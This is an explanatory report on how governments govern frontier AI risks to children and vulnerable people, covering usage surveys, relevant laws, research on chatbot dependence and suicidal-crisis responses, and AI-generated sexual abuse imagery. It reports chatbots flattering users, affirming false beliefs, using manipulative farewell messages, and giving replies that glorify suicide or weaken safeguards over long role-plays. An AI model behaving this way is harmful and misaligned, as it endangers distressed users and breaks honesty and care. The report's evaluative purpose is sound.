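# How governments identify and govern the risks of frontier AI to children and other vulnerable people

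## Frontier AI, vulnerable people and the laws that apply

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the products built on them, the best known of which are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. By late 2025, at least 700 million people a week used the leading systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Many users are children, and others are ill, grieving, isolated or old. They can be harmed by a wrong answer, a fraud, a sexualised fake photograph, or months of conversation that leave them worse off.

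Governments have dealt with these harms mostly through laws on children's online safety. Policy labelled "frontier AI" has focused on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or very large damage.

### Models, products and companies

A standard definition of frontier AI comes from the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published days before the first international summit on AI safety. It covers general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as "today's most advanced models". "General-purpose" excludes software with a single job, such as reading X-rays. Because the definition sets no fixed level of ability, a model at the frontier in 2023 has since dropped out of it, though people may still use products that run on that model. This relative standard suits catastrophic risk, because the newest abilities are the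 least understood. It suits the harms of conversation less well, because a less capable chatbot can also harm people who confide in it.

A model is a trained neural network, which is a large web of simple calculating units. The developer feeds the network huge quantities of text, images and audio, and software adjusts the strength of the connections between units until the outputs improve. The developer then refines the model, partly by rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer. Before a child can use the model on a phone, a company has to combine it with a chat window, web access, filters and other parts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with an interface and other tools. Many protections, such as age checks and filters that block harmful messages, are part of the system around the model.

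The company that runs an AI product may not be the one that trained the model. Developers sell access to their models, and other firms can build their own chatbots on them. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download. They cannot recall the model afterwards, and users can more easily remove its safeguards. When a conversation harms a user, one company may be able to change the model while another knows the user's age, so a law that binds only one of them can miss the company that could have prevented the harm.

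### Chatbots for tasks and chatbots for company

A chatbot is software that imitates human conversation and lets people talk to it in ordinary language. The UK government's consultation paper on children's lives online, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), adds that chatbots may remember context and tailor their replies to each user, and that companies offer them as separate services and inside other products.

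A general-purpose chatbot is for any task, while a companion chatbot is one that people use, or that a company designs, as a friend, partner or confidant. *Talking to machines*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, separates the two by how companies present them, with companions presented as sources of friendship and emotional support and assistants as tools for information and learning. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) instead defines a companion by its design, as an application that prompts users to engage with it in an emotionally meaningful way. Its examples include chatbots with custom voices and faces, but it notes that people can use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in the same way.

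One model can do both jobs because it continues whatever text it has received, and that text normally begins with instructions from the company that the user never sees. Depending on those instructions, it can write as a patient maths tutor or as an affectionate girlfriend with a name and a life story, without being retrained. Users can cause the same change by asking the chatbot to play a part or by starting to confide in it. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) gives an invented but plausible example in which a pupil finishes a maths exercise with a chatbot's help, then asks it why a friend has stopped speaking to them, and the conversation moves on to feeling left out.

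The Australian survey suggests how common that drift is. eSafety questioned 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. Only 8% had used a companion, while 78% had used an assistant. Half of those assistant users, or roughly four in ten of all the children, had turned to it for a personal or social reason, about five times the number who had used a companion. This category is broad and includes questions about physical health as well as talk about feelings. Even so, a rule that applied only to products sold as companions would miss much of what children tell chatbots. New York's legislators avoided that limit in a law of October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) explains that their definition depends on whether a system gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" to its users, regardless of how the product is labelled.

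### Vulnerability by group and by situation

Vulnerability can be defined by group. Children, older people and disabled people are, on average, more exposed to certain harms or less able to resist them. A ten-year-old, for example, may take a chatbot for a real friend. The UK government describes emotional dependence, meaning reliance on a chatbot that damages a person's life or relationships, as an emerging harm to which children may be especially susceptible. Groups are convenient for lawmakers because a company can check a date of birth, but they are coarse, and age alone does not show which children are more vulnerable than others. Internet Matters, a British charity, found in 2025 that children it classed as vulnerable were nearly three times as likely as other children to use companion chatbots for friendship, according to The Decoder's *Vulnerable kids are nearly three times more likely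 to use companion AI*.

The other way to identify vulnerable people is by their situation. A healthy 40-year-old man whose wife has just died, and who talks to a chatbot until four in the morning, belongs to no protected group, but for some months he may be in more danger than a level-headed 16-year-old. A mental health crisis or a period of isolation can have the same effect on anyone. *Passive social media use, AI companionship and online side hustles*, from Ofcom, the UK's communications and online safety regulator, reports that 54% of adults use AI tools and that about one in eight of those users turn to them for conversation. That makes about one adult in fifteen who might be at risk in this way, though most of them are presumably not in crisis.

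*Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* extends the situational view. It argues that some vulnerabilities develop through use, as when a person who was well at sign-up becomes dependent over weeks of conversation, and that laws with a fixed list of vulnerable groups cannot anticipate them. An age check can detect a child at sign-up, but to notice dependence that develops later, a company would have to monitor conversations for signs of distress, which would give users less privacy. Legislators have written several tests for who counts as vulnerable, and most rely mainly on group membership.

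### How many children use chatbots

The newest official figures are in Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November. It reports that 81% of children had used AI chatbots in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults, and that 35% of the children who used them did so daily. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. Sources differ on which children the 81% covers. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* says those aged 11 to 17, while Children of the Digital Age says internet users aged 8 to 17.

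Other surveys have produced quite different numbers. The table compares Ofcom's figure with figures from eSafety, Internet Matters, two American surveys (Pew Research Center, 2026; Common Sense Media, 2026) and an earlier Ofcom report from 2026 covered by the technology news site DIGIT.

| Source | Children | Date | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | UK, 8–17, online | Aug–Sept 2026 | Used a chatbot in the past six months | 81% |
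| DIGIT, on Ofcom | UK, 8–17 | 2026 | Use AI | 56% |
| The Decoder, on Internet Matters | UK, 9–17 | 2025 | Have used a chatbot | 64% |
| eSafety | Australia, 10–17 | Feb–Mar 2026 | Have used an AI assistant | 78% |
| Pew Research Center | US teenagers | Published Feb 2026 | Use chatbots | 64% |
| Common Sense Media | US, 9–17 | Published June 2026 | Use AI | 86% |

Some of the spread is probably real growth, and some comes from differences in the children's ages. The wording of the questions matters too. The two Ofcom figures differ by 25 points within a year, and DIGIT reported that many children did not seem to distinguish between AI tools, so a child may well deny using "AI" and then tick the name of a chatbot. Parents are an even less reliable source. In the Pew Research Center survey, only about half of them said their teenager used chatbots. The figures reasonably suggest that a clear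 majority of older children in all three countries use chatbots, but the exact percentages should carry little weight.

Figures for emotional use vary even more between surveys. In Ofcom's autumn survey, 53% of child users gave schoolwork as a reason for using AI and 9% gave company or someone to talk to, or about 7% of children online. The earlier Ofcom report found that 11% of all 8-to-17-year-olds used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend", a higher share even though that survey found fewer users. In Australia, 22% of children who had used an assistant or companion had chatted about their feelings or challenges, and 33% had asked for advice about what to do in a situation. Children of the Digital Age points out that a child who asks for advice may not think of it as companionship. Internet Matters asked more directly about isolation, and 12% of child users said they turned to chatbots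 because they had no one else to talk to.

None of these percentages measures harm. The closest is eSafety's finding that 20% of users reported a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction, which does not show how many were harmed. In the UK government's *Beyond the headlines*, from June 2026, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser wrote that research was too limited on both the benefits and the harms of children's online lives, and cited studies in which AI companions supported wellbeing. The same article argued that gaps in the evidence did not mean government should wait.

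### The laws a harm may fall under

Six bodies of law can apply when a chatbot or an image generator harms someone. They bind different people and cover different kinds of damage.

- Frontier safety law binds the developers of the most capable models and is mostly about catastrophic risk, as with the parts of the EU's AI Act on models that pose "risks of large-scale harm".
- Online safety law, such as the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, makes online services assess and reduce the risk that users will meet illegal content or that children will meet harmful content.
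- Consumer protection law forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, and Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported that eight US states had sued OpenAI under it that October.
- Product liability law lets people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product that injured them, and families have brought lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI over teenagers' deaths.
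- Medical device rules apply to software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment, so they can reach a chatbot on sale as therapy for depression but usually not a general-purpose one in which a depressed person confides.
- Criminal law punishes particular acts, and by March 2026 UK ministers had proposed an offence for AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material and promised another for "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

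A single conversation may fall under several of these laws or hardly any. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its own user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Adding web search changes this, though the risk to a child may be the same. Illegal content duties also leave a gap, because they concern what a message contains, and a child can come to depend on a chatbot through thousands of lawful messages.

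### Two strands of policy, 2023 to 2026

Policy on frontier AI and policy on protecting people online developed largely separately. Frontier AI policy took shape around the summit at Bletchley Park, where the UK government named misuse, loss of control and societal harms as the risks to manage. Online safety policy came out of worries about social media and pornography, so the Online Safety Act imposed its main duties on search engines and services where users share material with each other.

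The separation has lasted. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their review to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out privacy and bias, which the first edition had covered. The review still covers companion apps, under risks to human autonomy. These apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness. In the House of Commons on 8 September 2026, a minister's statement on protecting children online came just before a separate item on artificial superintelligence (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). The order of business is weak evidence by itself, and at the start of 2026 one British minister was responsible for both AI and online safety.

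Rules for frontier AI and rules to protect children have also begun to use similar methods. In 2023 British officials suggested that frontier developers assess a model's risks before release and submit to independent audit. California's law of September 2026 requires chatbot developers to do much the same for risks to children.

The main steps on both sides were these:

- 2023: The UK Parliament passed the Online Safety Act. On 1 and 2 November governments met at Bletchley Park, discussed frontier risk together for the first time, and set the *International AI Safety Report* in motion.
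- May 2024 and February 2025: Further summits followed in Seoul and Paris.
- July 2025: UK rules began to require effective age checks for pornography and other highly unsuitable content.
- October 2025: eSafety sent information orders, legal demands for answers, to four providers of companion chatbots.
- December 2025: Australia began to require social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts.
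- February and March 2026: The UK prime minister announced powers to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act, and the government opened its consultation on children's lives online.
- September 2026: California's governor signed the law on risk assessments and audits for chatbots that children use.
- 28 October 2026: New York's governor signed a ban on a dozen kinds of "unsafe" chatbot feature for under-18s, with effect from 1 January 2027.
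- 8 December 2026: The UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) opened a seven-week consultation on how to use a new power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to extend illegal content duties to more chatbots. Ministers plan to put the regulations before Parliament in 2027.

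## How long conversations with chatbots harm young and distressed users

A chatbot can harm someone with a single reply, for example by encouraging a suicidal teenager instead of giving a helpline number. Much of the recent research concerns a slower harm, which builds up over weeks through messages that would each look innocent to an outsider. In the usual account, training makes the model agreeable, and memory and a persona make it feel like a person. Because it answers at any hour, people tell it things they tell nobody else. Its safeguards may weaken as the conversation grows, and its reassurance may then replace human help or confirm a false belief. The evidence is fairly good for the early steps but weaker for the later ones, where researchers have to show that the chatbot made someone worse.

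### How training produces agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, even when doing so is untruthful or against the user's interests. It can arise without any developer intending it, because human raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, and training on their preferences makes such replies more likely, whether or not they are true. This does little harm when a user wants praise for a recipe, but it can be dangerous when a user writes that everyone would be better off without them.

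Chatbots go along with users' feelings as well as their opinions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which chatbots mirrored the emotional tone of users' messages and echoed users' beliefs at the expense of facts. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) connects this to older findings in psychology that dwelling on distress deepens it and that a belief that keeps receiving support can survive evidence against it. A friend who objects, or gets bored and changes the subject, interrupts both processes, which a sycophantic chatbot does less often.

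### Why the system comes to feel like someone

People attribute minds to chatbots largely because chatbots can hold a fluent, open-ended conversation, which until recently only people could do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. The review notes that people credited even ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, with understanding, and that knowing a system is a computer may not stop users from responding to it as if it had a mind.

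*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers and identified three properties that make a relationship with a chatbot seem mutual. The chatbot's replies fit what the user has just written, its memory gives the two a shared history, and its persona has a recognisable character. Some of these users knew that their companion was artificial and still reported guilt, obligation or grief.

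Users often choose the chatbot's persona themselves. In interviews with 16 adult users for Deng, Xie and colleagues' *Beyond Her* (2026), people described picking characters to suit their mood, and one called such a character "like a mirror to my feelings". This could make sycophancy worse, since a person who feels low may pick a character that matches that mood.

General-purpose chatbots offer some of the same choices. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026, lets teenagers increase its warmth and enthusiasm, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid the model from encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. The company says the setting does not blur the difference between a tool and a human relationship, but a teenager who has chosen the warmest setting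 may not keep that difference in mind.

### What people disclose and what they get back

People disclose more when they feel less exposed. A chatbot doesn't react with shock and is available at any hour, and one of Deng and colleagues' interviewees valued a companion that would "never be tired of giving you tips". Namvarpour and colleagues add that users feel safe from other people's judgement, which has no bearing on what the company does with the text.

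The risk is that a distressed user confides in a chatbot and nobody who could help finds out. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reported the death of a 29-year-old American woman who had confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. The case shows that a conversation can contain a warning that never reaches the people close to the user, though it cannot establish whether the chatbot made her condition worse.

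In a June 2026 audit of about 47,000 turns of real conversation, Chu and colleagues studied how chatbots reply when users disclose a vulnerability. Users of two companion services, Replika and Character.AI, had donated 145 usable transcripts, and another 110 people had talked every week for four weeks to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers classified each user message by the vulnerability it expressed (distress with an outside cause, distress from within, a request for help, a significant belief, or none) and each reply by what it did, such as giving advice, asking a question or agreeing with a belief. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would best explain observed choices, to estimate the probability of each type of reply to each type of message on each platform.

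When users disclosed distress from within, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to offer advice or practical help, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika was 22 points more likely than Character.AI to ask follow-up questions. The audit found no reliable difference in how often the three agreed with a significant belief, but it had only 47 Replika conversations and could easily have missed a real difference.

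Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps between the companion and GPT-4.1 conversations may partly reflect different people and settings, because companion users chose which transcripts to donate, while the GPT-4.1 conversations came from a controlled study. A language model did most of the classifying, and it missed about two thirds of the replies in which human coders found a chatbot pushing back, setting a boundary or referring the user to help. The chatbots therefore probably did these things more often than the audit shows.

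### Safeguards over a long conversation

When a conversation starts, the company's instructions make up much of the text that the model continues, but after several hundred messages, most of that text is the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. If those form an affectionate or despairing role-play, the model is most likely to continue it. This is a plausible reason for safeguards to weaken, and a filter that checks one message at a time will not detect the gradual change.

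OpenAI has treated long conversations as a weak spot. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations about self-harm or suicide, using examples it chose because they were likely to go wrong. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test and graded the results itself.

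Chu and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions as the four weeks went on. When the distress came from within, it increasingly set boundaries or referred people elsewhere. A referral may be what someone needs, but the drop in questions is more worrying, because asking is normally how a helper learns that a situation has become more serious. In an exploratory comparison, GPT-4.1 also asked fewer questions of users who already had high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness.

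A long test would be hard to run on real children. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play children, adolescents and young adults who talked to an AI companion every day for 30 simulated days, with up to seven exchanges a day. Software carried memories forward and updated each character's psychological state overnight. Six models played the companion across 24 kinds of risk and three levels of vulnerability, giving 432 trials and 12,960 simulated days. An automated judge scored each day from 0 to 4, where 4 was safest.

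Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate how safe chatbots are, especially for adolescents. They tracked the share of trials in which the average score so far was at least as high as the day 1 score. By day 30, that share had fallen to between 37.5% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 55.6% for GPT-4o.

That fall is weaker evidence of declining safety than it looks, because it could also happen without any deterioration. The share starts at 100% by definition, since the average and the first score are the same on day 1. It would then drop to near half even if a model's behaviour only fluctuated from day to day, because roughly half of all first days will be better than that model's average. If a trial opens with a perfect 4, a single lower score keeps its average below 4 for good.

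On average, AI companions scored lowest on stopping users from trusting them too much (about 2.6) and limiting emotional dependence (about 2.8), and higher on behavioural safety (above 3.1). Among age groups, average scores were lowest for young adults and children aged three to six. All six models scored lower on keeping an appropriate distance in intimate conversation with a moderately vulnerable teenager, who tested boundaries gradually, than with a highly vulnerable one. Open distress seems to trigger safeguards that hints do not, at least when another language model plays the teenager.

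### Responses to a suicidal crisis

Chatbots do not always reply safely, even when users are openly distressed. Liao, Lim and colleagues tested companion apps and general-purpose chatbots under the same conditions in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026). The researchers work at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a regulator, and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

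A language model played six characters, including two teenagers and an elderly widow. Each character appeared at two stages of a crisis, one in which they were thinking about suicide without a plan and one in which they were planning it. Clinicians regard these stages as different in kind and as needing different responses. At each stage, each character had ten 20-turn conversations with each of eight configurations of the public chatbot products, making 960 conversations in all. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating a harmful belief or acting as a substitute for professional care, and for seven protective ones.

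The table gives the share of conversations in which the judge found at least five instances of harmful behaviour. Character.AI appears three times because it lets users talk to characters with different personalities.

| Product | Type | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | Companion | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | Companion | 86.7% |
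| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | Companion | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | General-purpose | 82.5% |
| Replika | Companion | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General-purpose | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | General-purpose | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General-purpose | 10.0% |

Grok, a general-purpose product, did about as badly as the companions, which matters for anyone who wants to regulate companions as a separate class. The character that presented itself as a therapist had the highest rate. Even the two safest products produced at least one harmful instance in nearly half of their conversations, though usually an isolated one.

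Products also moved in opposite directions as the crisis deepened. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23.3% at the thinking stage to 10% at the planning stage, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Replika's average rose from 6 to 18 harmful instances per conversation. At the planning stage, 170 of the 240 companion conversations included at least one reply that glorified suicide, moved the user closer to acting or gave dangerous information. Companion apps also took the place of professional care far more often at this stage.

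Chatbots that recognised the danger did not reliably avoid causing harm. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations and still had one of the highest rates of harm. Companion apps offered plenty of sympathetic listening at the thinking stage, which a parent glancing at the conversation might well find kind, but their rate of referral to crisis help was 5.4%, against 82.9% for the general-purpose models.

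The gaps are very large, so the ranking probably reflects real differences, but the exact percentages are less certain. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but that does not validate the judge's verdicts on the transcripts. The judge came from OpenAI, which also makes one of the safest products. The judge may also have reacted more strongly to the explicit language of the planning stage. Companies update these products without notice, so the figures describe only mid-2026.

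Some safeguards operate outside the conversation, such as alerts to parents. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, an October 2026 report from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, used more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT's teenage version. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, no alert arrived. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s.

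OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story, also reports that the testers accepted they had linked some accounts too recently. But they said that others had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Either way, the alerts could miss a teenager in crisis on the first evening. Human review offers limited backup. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material.

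### Reassurance in place of people

Heavy use becomes emotional dependence only when it damages a person's life or relationships. One user interviewed by Deng and colleagues described this turning point. The AI companion brought relief, but the user later noticed a preference for talking to it instead of people, "and that realization feels bad".

Namvarpour and colleagues collected 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts, which they selected from 895,600 posts in 260 communities. Users wrote about finding comfort and practising for real relationships, but also about attachment to chatbots that took time away from friends and schoolwork. Some described role-plays that turned romantic or sexual when they didn't want them to.

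The study is good evidence of what dependence is like, but it can't show how common dependence is, because the researchers' filter favoured posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems. Contented users were unlikely to appear. Software also inferred which users were teenagers from clues such as school and parents. In a check on 1,000 posts, 95% of those it labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts.

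People can become dependent on chatbots that don't act as romantic partners. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 248,830 Reddit posts and sorted the AI companions in them by role. Romantic partners were associated with strong attachment and with use as a way to manage moods, but signs of disruption to daily life appeared more often with companions acting as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%). The researchers inferred these signs from the posts, without any clinical assessment. The result still suggests that a rule against romantic chatbots would leave a lot of dependence unaddressed.

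Some apps also make it harder to end a conversation. A 2025 audit by Freitas and colleagues, cited by Chu and colleagues, documented emotional tactics used when users tried to leave. A manipulative farewell message might, for example, suggest that the companion will be lonely without the user. Companies that profit from longer sessions have little reason to remove such messages. The messages probably work best on users who already feel guilt or obligation towards the chatbot, which Namvarpour and colleagues found among apparent teenagers.

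The other danger is that reassurance confirms a false belief. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* gathered accounts from ChatGPT users whose grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas the chatbot had affirmed. Memory can add to the effect of sycophancy, because a false belief the chatbot accepted yesterday may be in the text it works from today as an established fact. Chu and colleagues also cite clinical reports of delusions linked to AI that required treatment in a psychiatric hospital. However, people developed delusions before chatbots existed, and a case report cannot show whether the patient would have developed one without the chatbot.

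### Whether the chatbot is the cause

Loneliness may lead people to talk more to chatbots, so researchers need to assign people at random to different kinds of use to separate cause from effect. Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people, whose average age was about 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss set personal topics, set impersonal topics or anything they liked.

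The randomly assigned conditions had modest and mixed effects. After adjusting for time spent, people assigned to either voice ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text, although these advantages faded among heavy users. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose their topics. Their lower dependence does not fit well with the idea that confiding in a chatbot creates dependence. Adjusting for time also weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives, because people talked longer to the voice versions, so time spent was partly a result of the group they were in.

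The best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may not have caused these outcomes. The researchers adjusted for participants' scores at the start, which removes part of this problem. The adjustment can't account for events during the study, such as a breakup in the second week that leads someone to talk to ChatGPT every night and also leaves them lonely at the end of the month.

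The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across all participants, and Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both declines. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects on a 15-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot for three hours a night.

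To study the effect of taking a chatbot away, Deng and colleagues had 102 adults talk to role-play characters for a week on a platform the researchers had built, then stop for a week. Depression scores fell during the first week in two groups that had begun with raised distress. In one of them, scores rose again after the companion was removed, and the researchers interpret this as a rebound after temporary relief.

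That group had ten members. The paper reports the rise as statistically significant (p = 0.040), but the test statistic it gives (Z = 1.05) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, so chance could easily have produced the rise. The study had no comparison group that kept its companion, and it excluded people with serious mental health conditions, who may be most at risk.

Ethics committees are unlikely to approve a trial that assigns distressed teenagers to heavy chatbot use. A trial that helped some heavy users cut down and compared them with others who didn't would be easier to defend and would give better evidence about cause. For now, the experiments show that chatbot design affects how people fare, but the evidence that long use makes people worse is mainly correlational. Proving cause is even harder for the families suing OpenAI and Character.AI, because each must argue that a chatbot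 harmed one particular person.

### How many users show signs of distress

The most widely quoted figures on scale come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice.

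Dawn's *Over a million people every week show 'suicidal intent' on ChatGPT* (2025) puts the number of users showing suicidal intent at 1.2 million a week. That is 0.15% of 800 million, and OpenAI had reported more than 800 million weekly users. The same calculation for psychosis or mania gives about 560,000 people.

These totals are rough. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method could alter the estimates considerably, and false alarms are the main reason. If one user in a thousand is in danger, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, about half of the people it flags will not be in danger. A real detector could also miss people who hide their distress. The estimates also count everyone who shows signs of distress on ChatGPT, and most of them may have been distressed before they opened it.

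OpenAI also reported that, by its own definitions, an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in these areas by 65% to 80%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found a smaller drop of 39% to 52%. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which shows that experts can differ on the right reply.

OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates of the same kind. Its first report on teenagers, in October 2026, covered how long they used ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reported that teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2% talked to the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch. The average is reassuring about typical teenagers, but it hides the small minority who have very long chats, and any serious dependence is likely to be among them.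 According to 凤凰网, OpenAI also said that nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes. One cannot tell whether the reminder worked without knowing how many would have stopped anyway.

### What users gain

Many people feel better after talking to a chatbot, and studies that document harm usually find this too. In Deng and colleagues' study, mood rose during daily sessions in all four groups of users, though in the most anxious group the rise was too small to rule out chance. Agarwal and colleagues extracted slightly more benefits than harms from the Reddit posts they studied, 11,245 against 10,852. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, and some evidence that chatbots may help prevent suicide.

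Chatbots offer teenagers some benefits that are hard to get elsewhere. Namvarpour and colleagues found that some users explored their identity with a companion chatbot or rehearsed a difficult conversation before having it with a person. Most teenage use is more mundane. According to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. OpenAI has an interest in reporting a high figure, and the same teenagers may also use ChatGPT for personal matters.

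The value of a chatbot depends a good deal on who else the user can talk to. The same reply may lead one teenager to put off calling a friend and be the only kind response another gets that day. Some of the children Internet Matters surveyed had nobody else to talk to. Rules against chatbots acting like friends would protect some children from dependence but take comfort away from others, and no study has yet measured how the two effects compare.

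Evidence for benefit has the same weaknesses as evidence for harm. It relies heavily on what users report, often within minutes, and a person who is becoming dependent may report feeling better every time. Some evidence suggests that design matters. In Deng and colleagues' study, characters who acted as mentors or supportive friends lifted mood in every group, while romantic and antagonistic characters had much more variable effects. But participants picked their own characters, so those who chose a mentor may have differed from the others from the start.

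## Sexual abuse imagery and sexualised fakes of real people

Sexual images cause harm directly when somebody makes or shares them, whereas it is hard to prove that months of conversation with a chatbot made someone ill. The victim may never have used the product that made the image. If a boy puts a classmate's photograph into an app that removes clothes, an age check on her own account does not protect her.

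### What generative models changed

Faking a convincing sexual photograph used to take skill and time. With generative models it takes almost no skill or time, and an ordinary school or holiday photograph is enough to start from. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a UK charity whose analysts assess child sexual abuse material and get it removed. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) explains why such imagery is hard to prevent. An image model learns visual concepts separately and can combine them in ways that did not appear in its training data. A model that has learned "child" and "sexual activity" can therefore produce abuse imagery unless its developer adds effective safeguards.

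People can also adapt a downloadable model to generate images of a specific person. The IWF has found such models trained on pictures of known victims, including a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and strangers can still use such a model to make new images of her being abused.

The person responsible is often someone the victim knows. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports of child sexual exploitation from companies and the public. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse imagery identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender had direct access to the child. In South Korea, thousands of sexual deepfakes spread through more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions in 2024. The IWF reports that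 over 80% of those arrested were teenagers. Strangers also use the technology for blackmail. NCMEC has seen offenders make an explicit fake of a child who refused to send a real picture, then use the fake to demand more.

For investigators, a new photograph of abuse is normally a sign that a child needs help. Realistic fakes make that sign less reliable, so police may search for a child who does not exist while a real victim waits. IWF analysts can sometimes recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the child and know that the scene never happened. They cannot do this for a child nobody has identified. Labels on AI-generated material would save time, but companies seldom supply them. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff classed more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had flagged just over 11,000.

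The IWF rejects the argument that images of wholly invented children could be a harmless substitute for offenders. It cites a survey of 5,171 people in which 44% said that viewing abuse material had made them think about seeking contact with children, and 37% said they had gone on to seek it. The survey relied on self-reports and covered abuse material in general, so it cannot isolate the effect of AI images. The IWF knows of no evidence that such images work as a substitute, and many pictures of supposedly invented children come from models trained on images of real victims.

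### What the counts measure

The IWF's newest count covers only still images. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that analysts judged 6,310 AI images to be illegal abuse material in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025.

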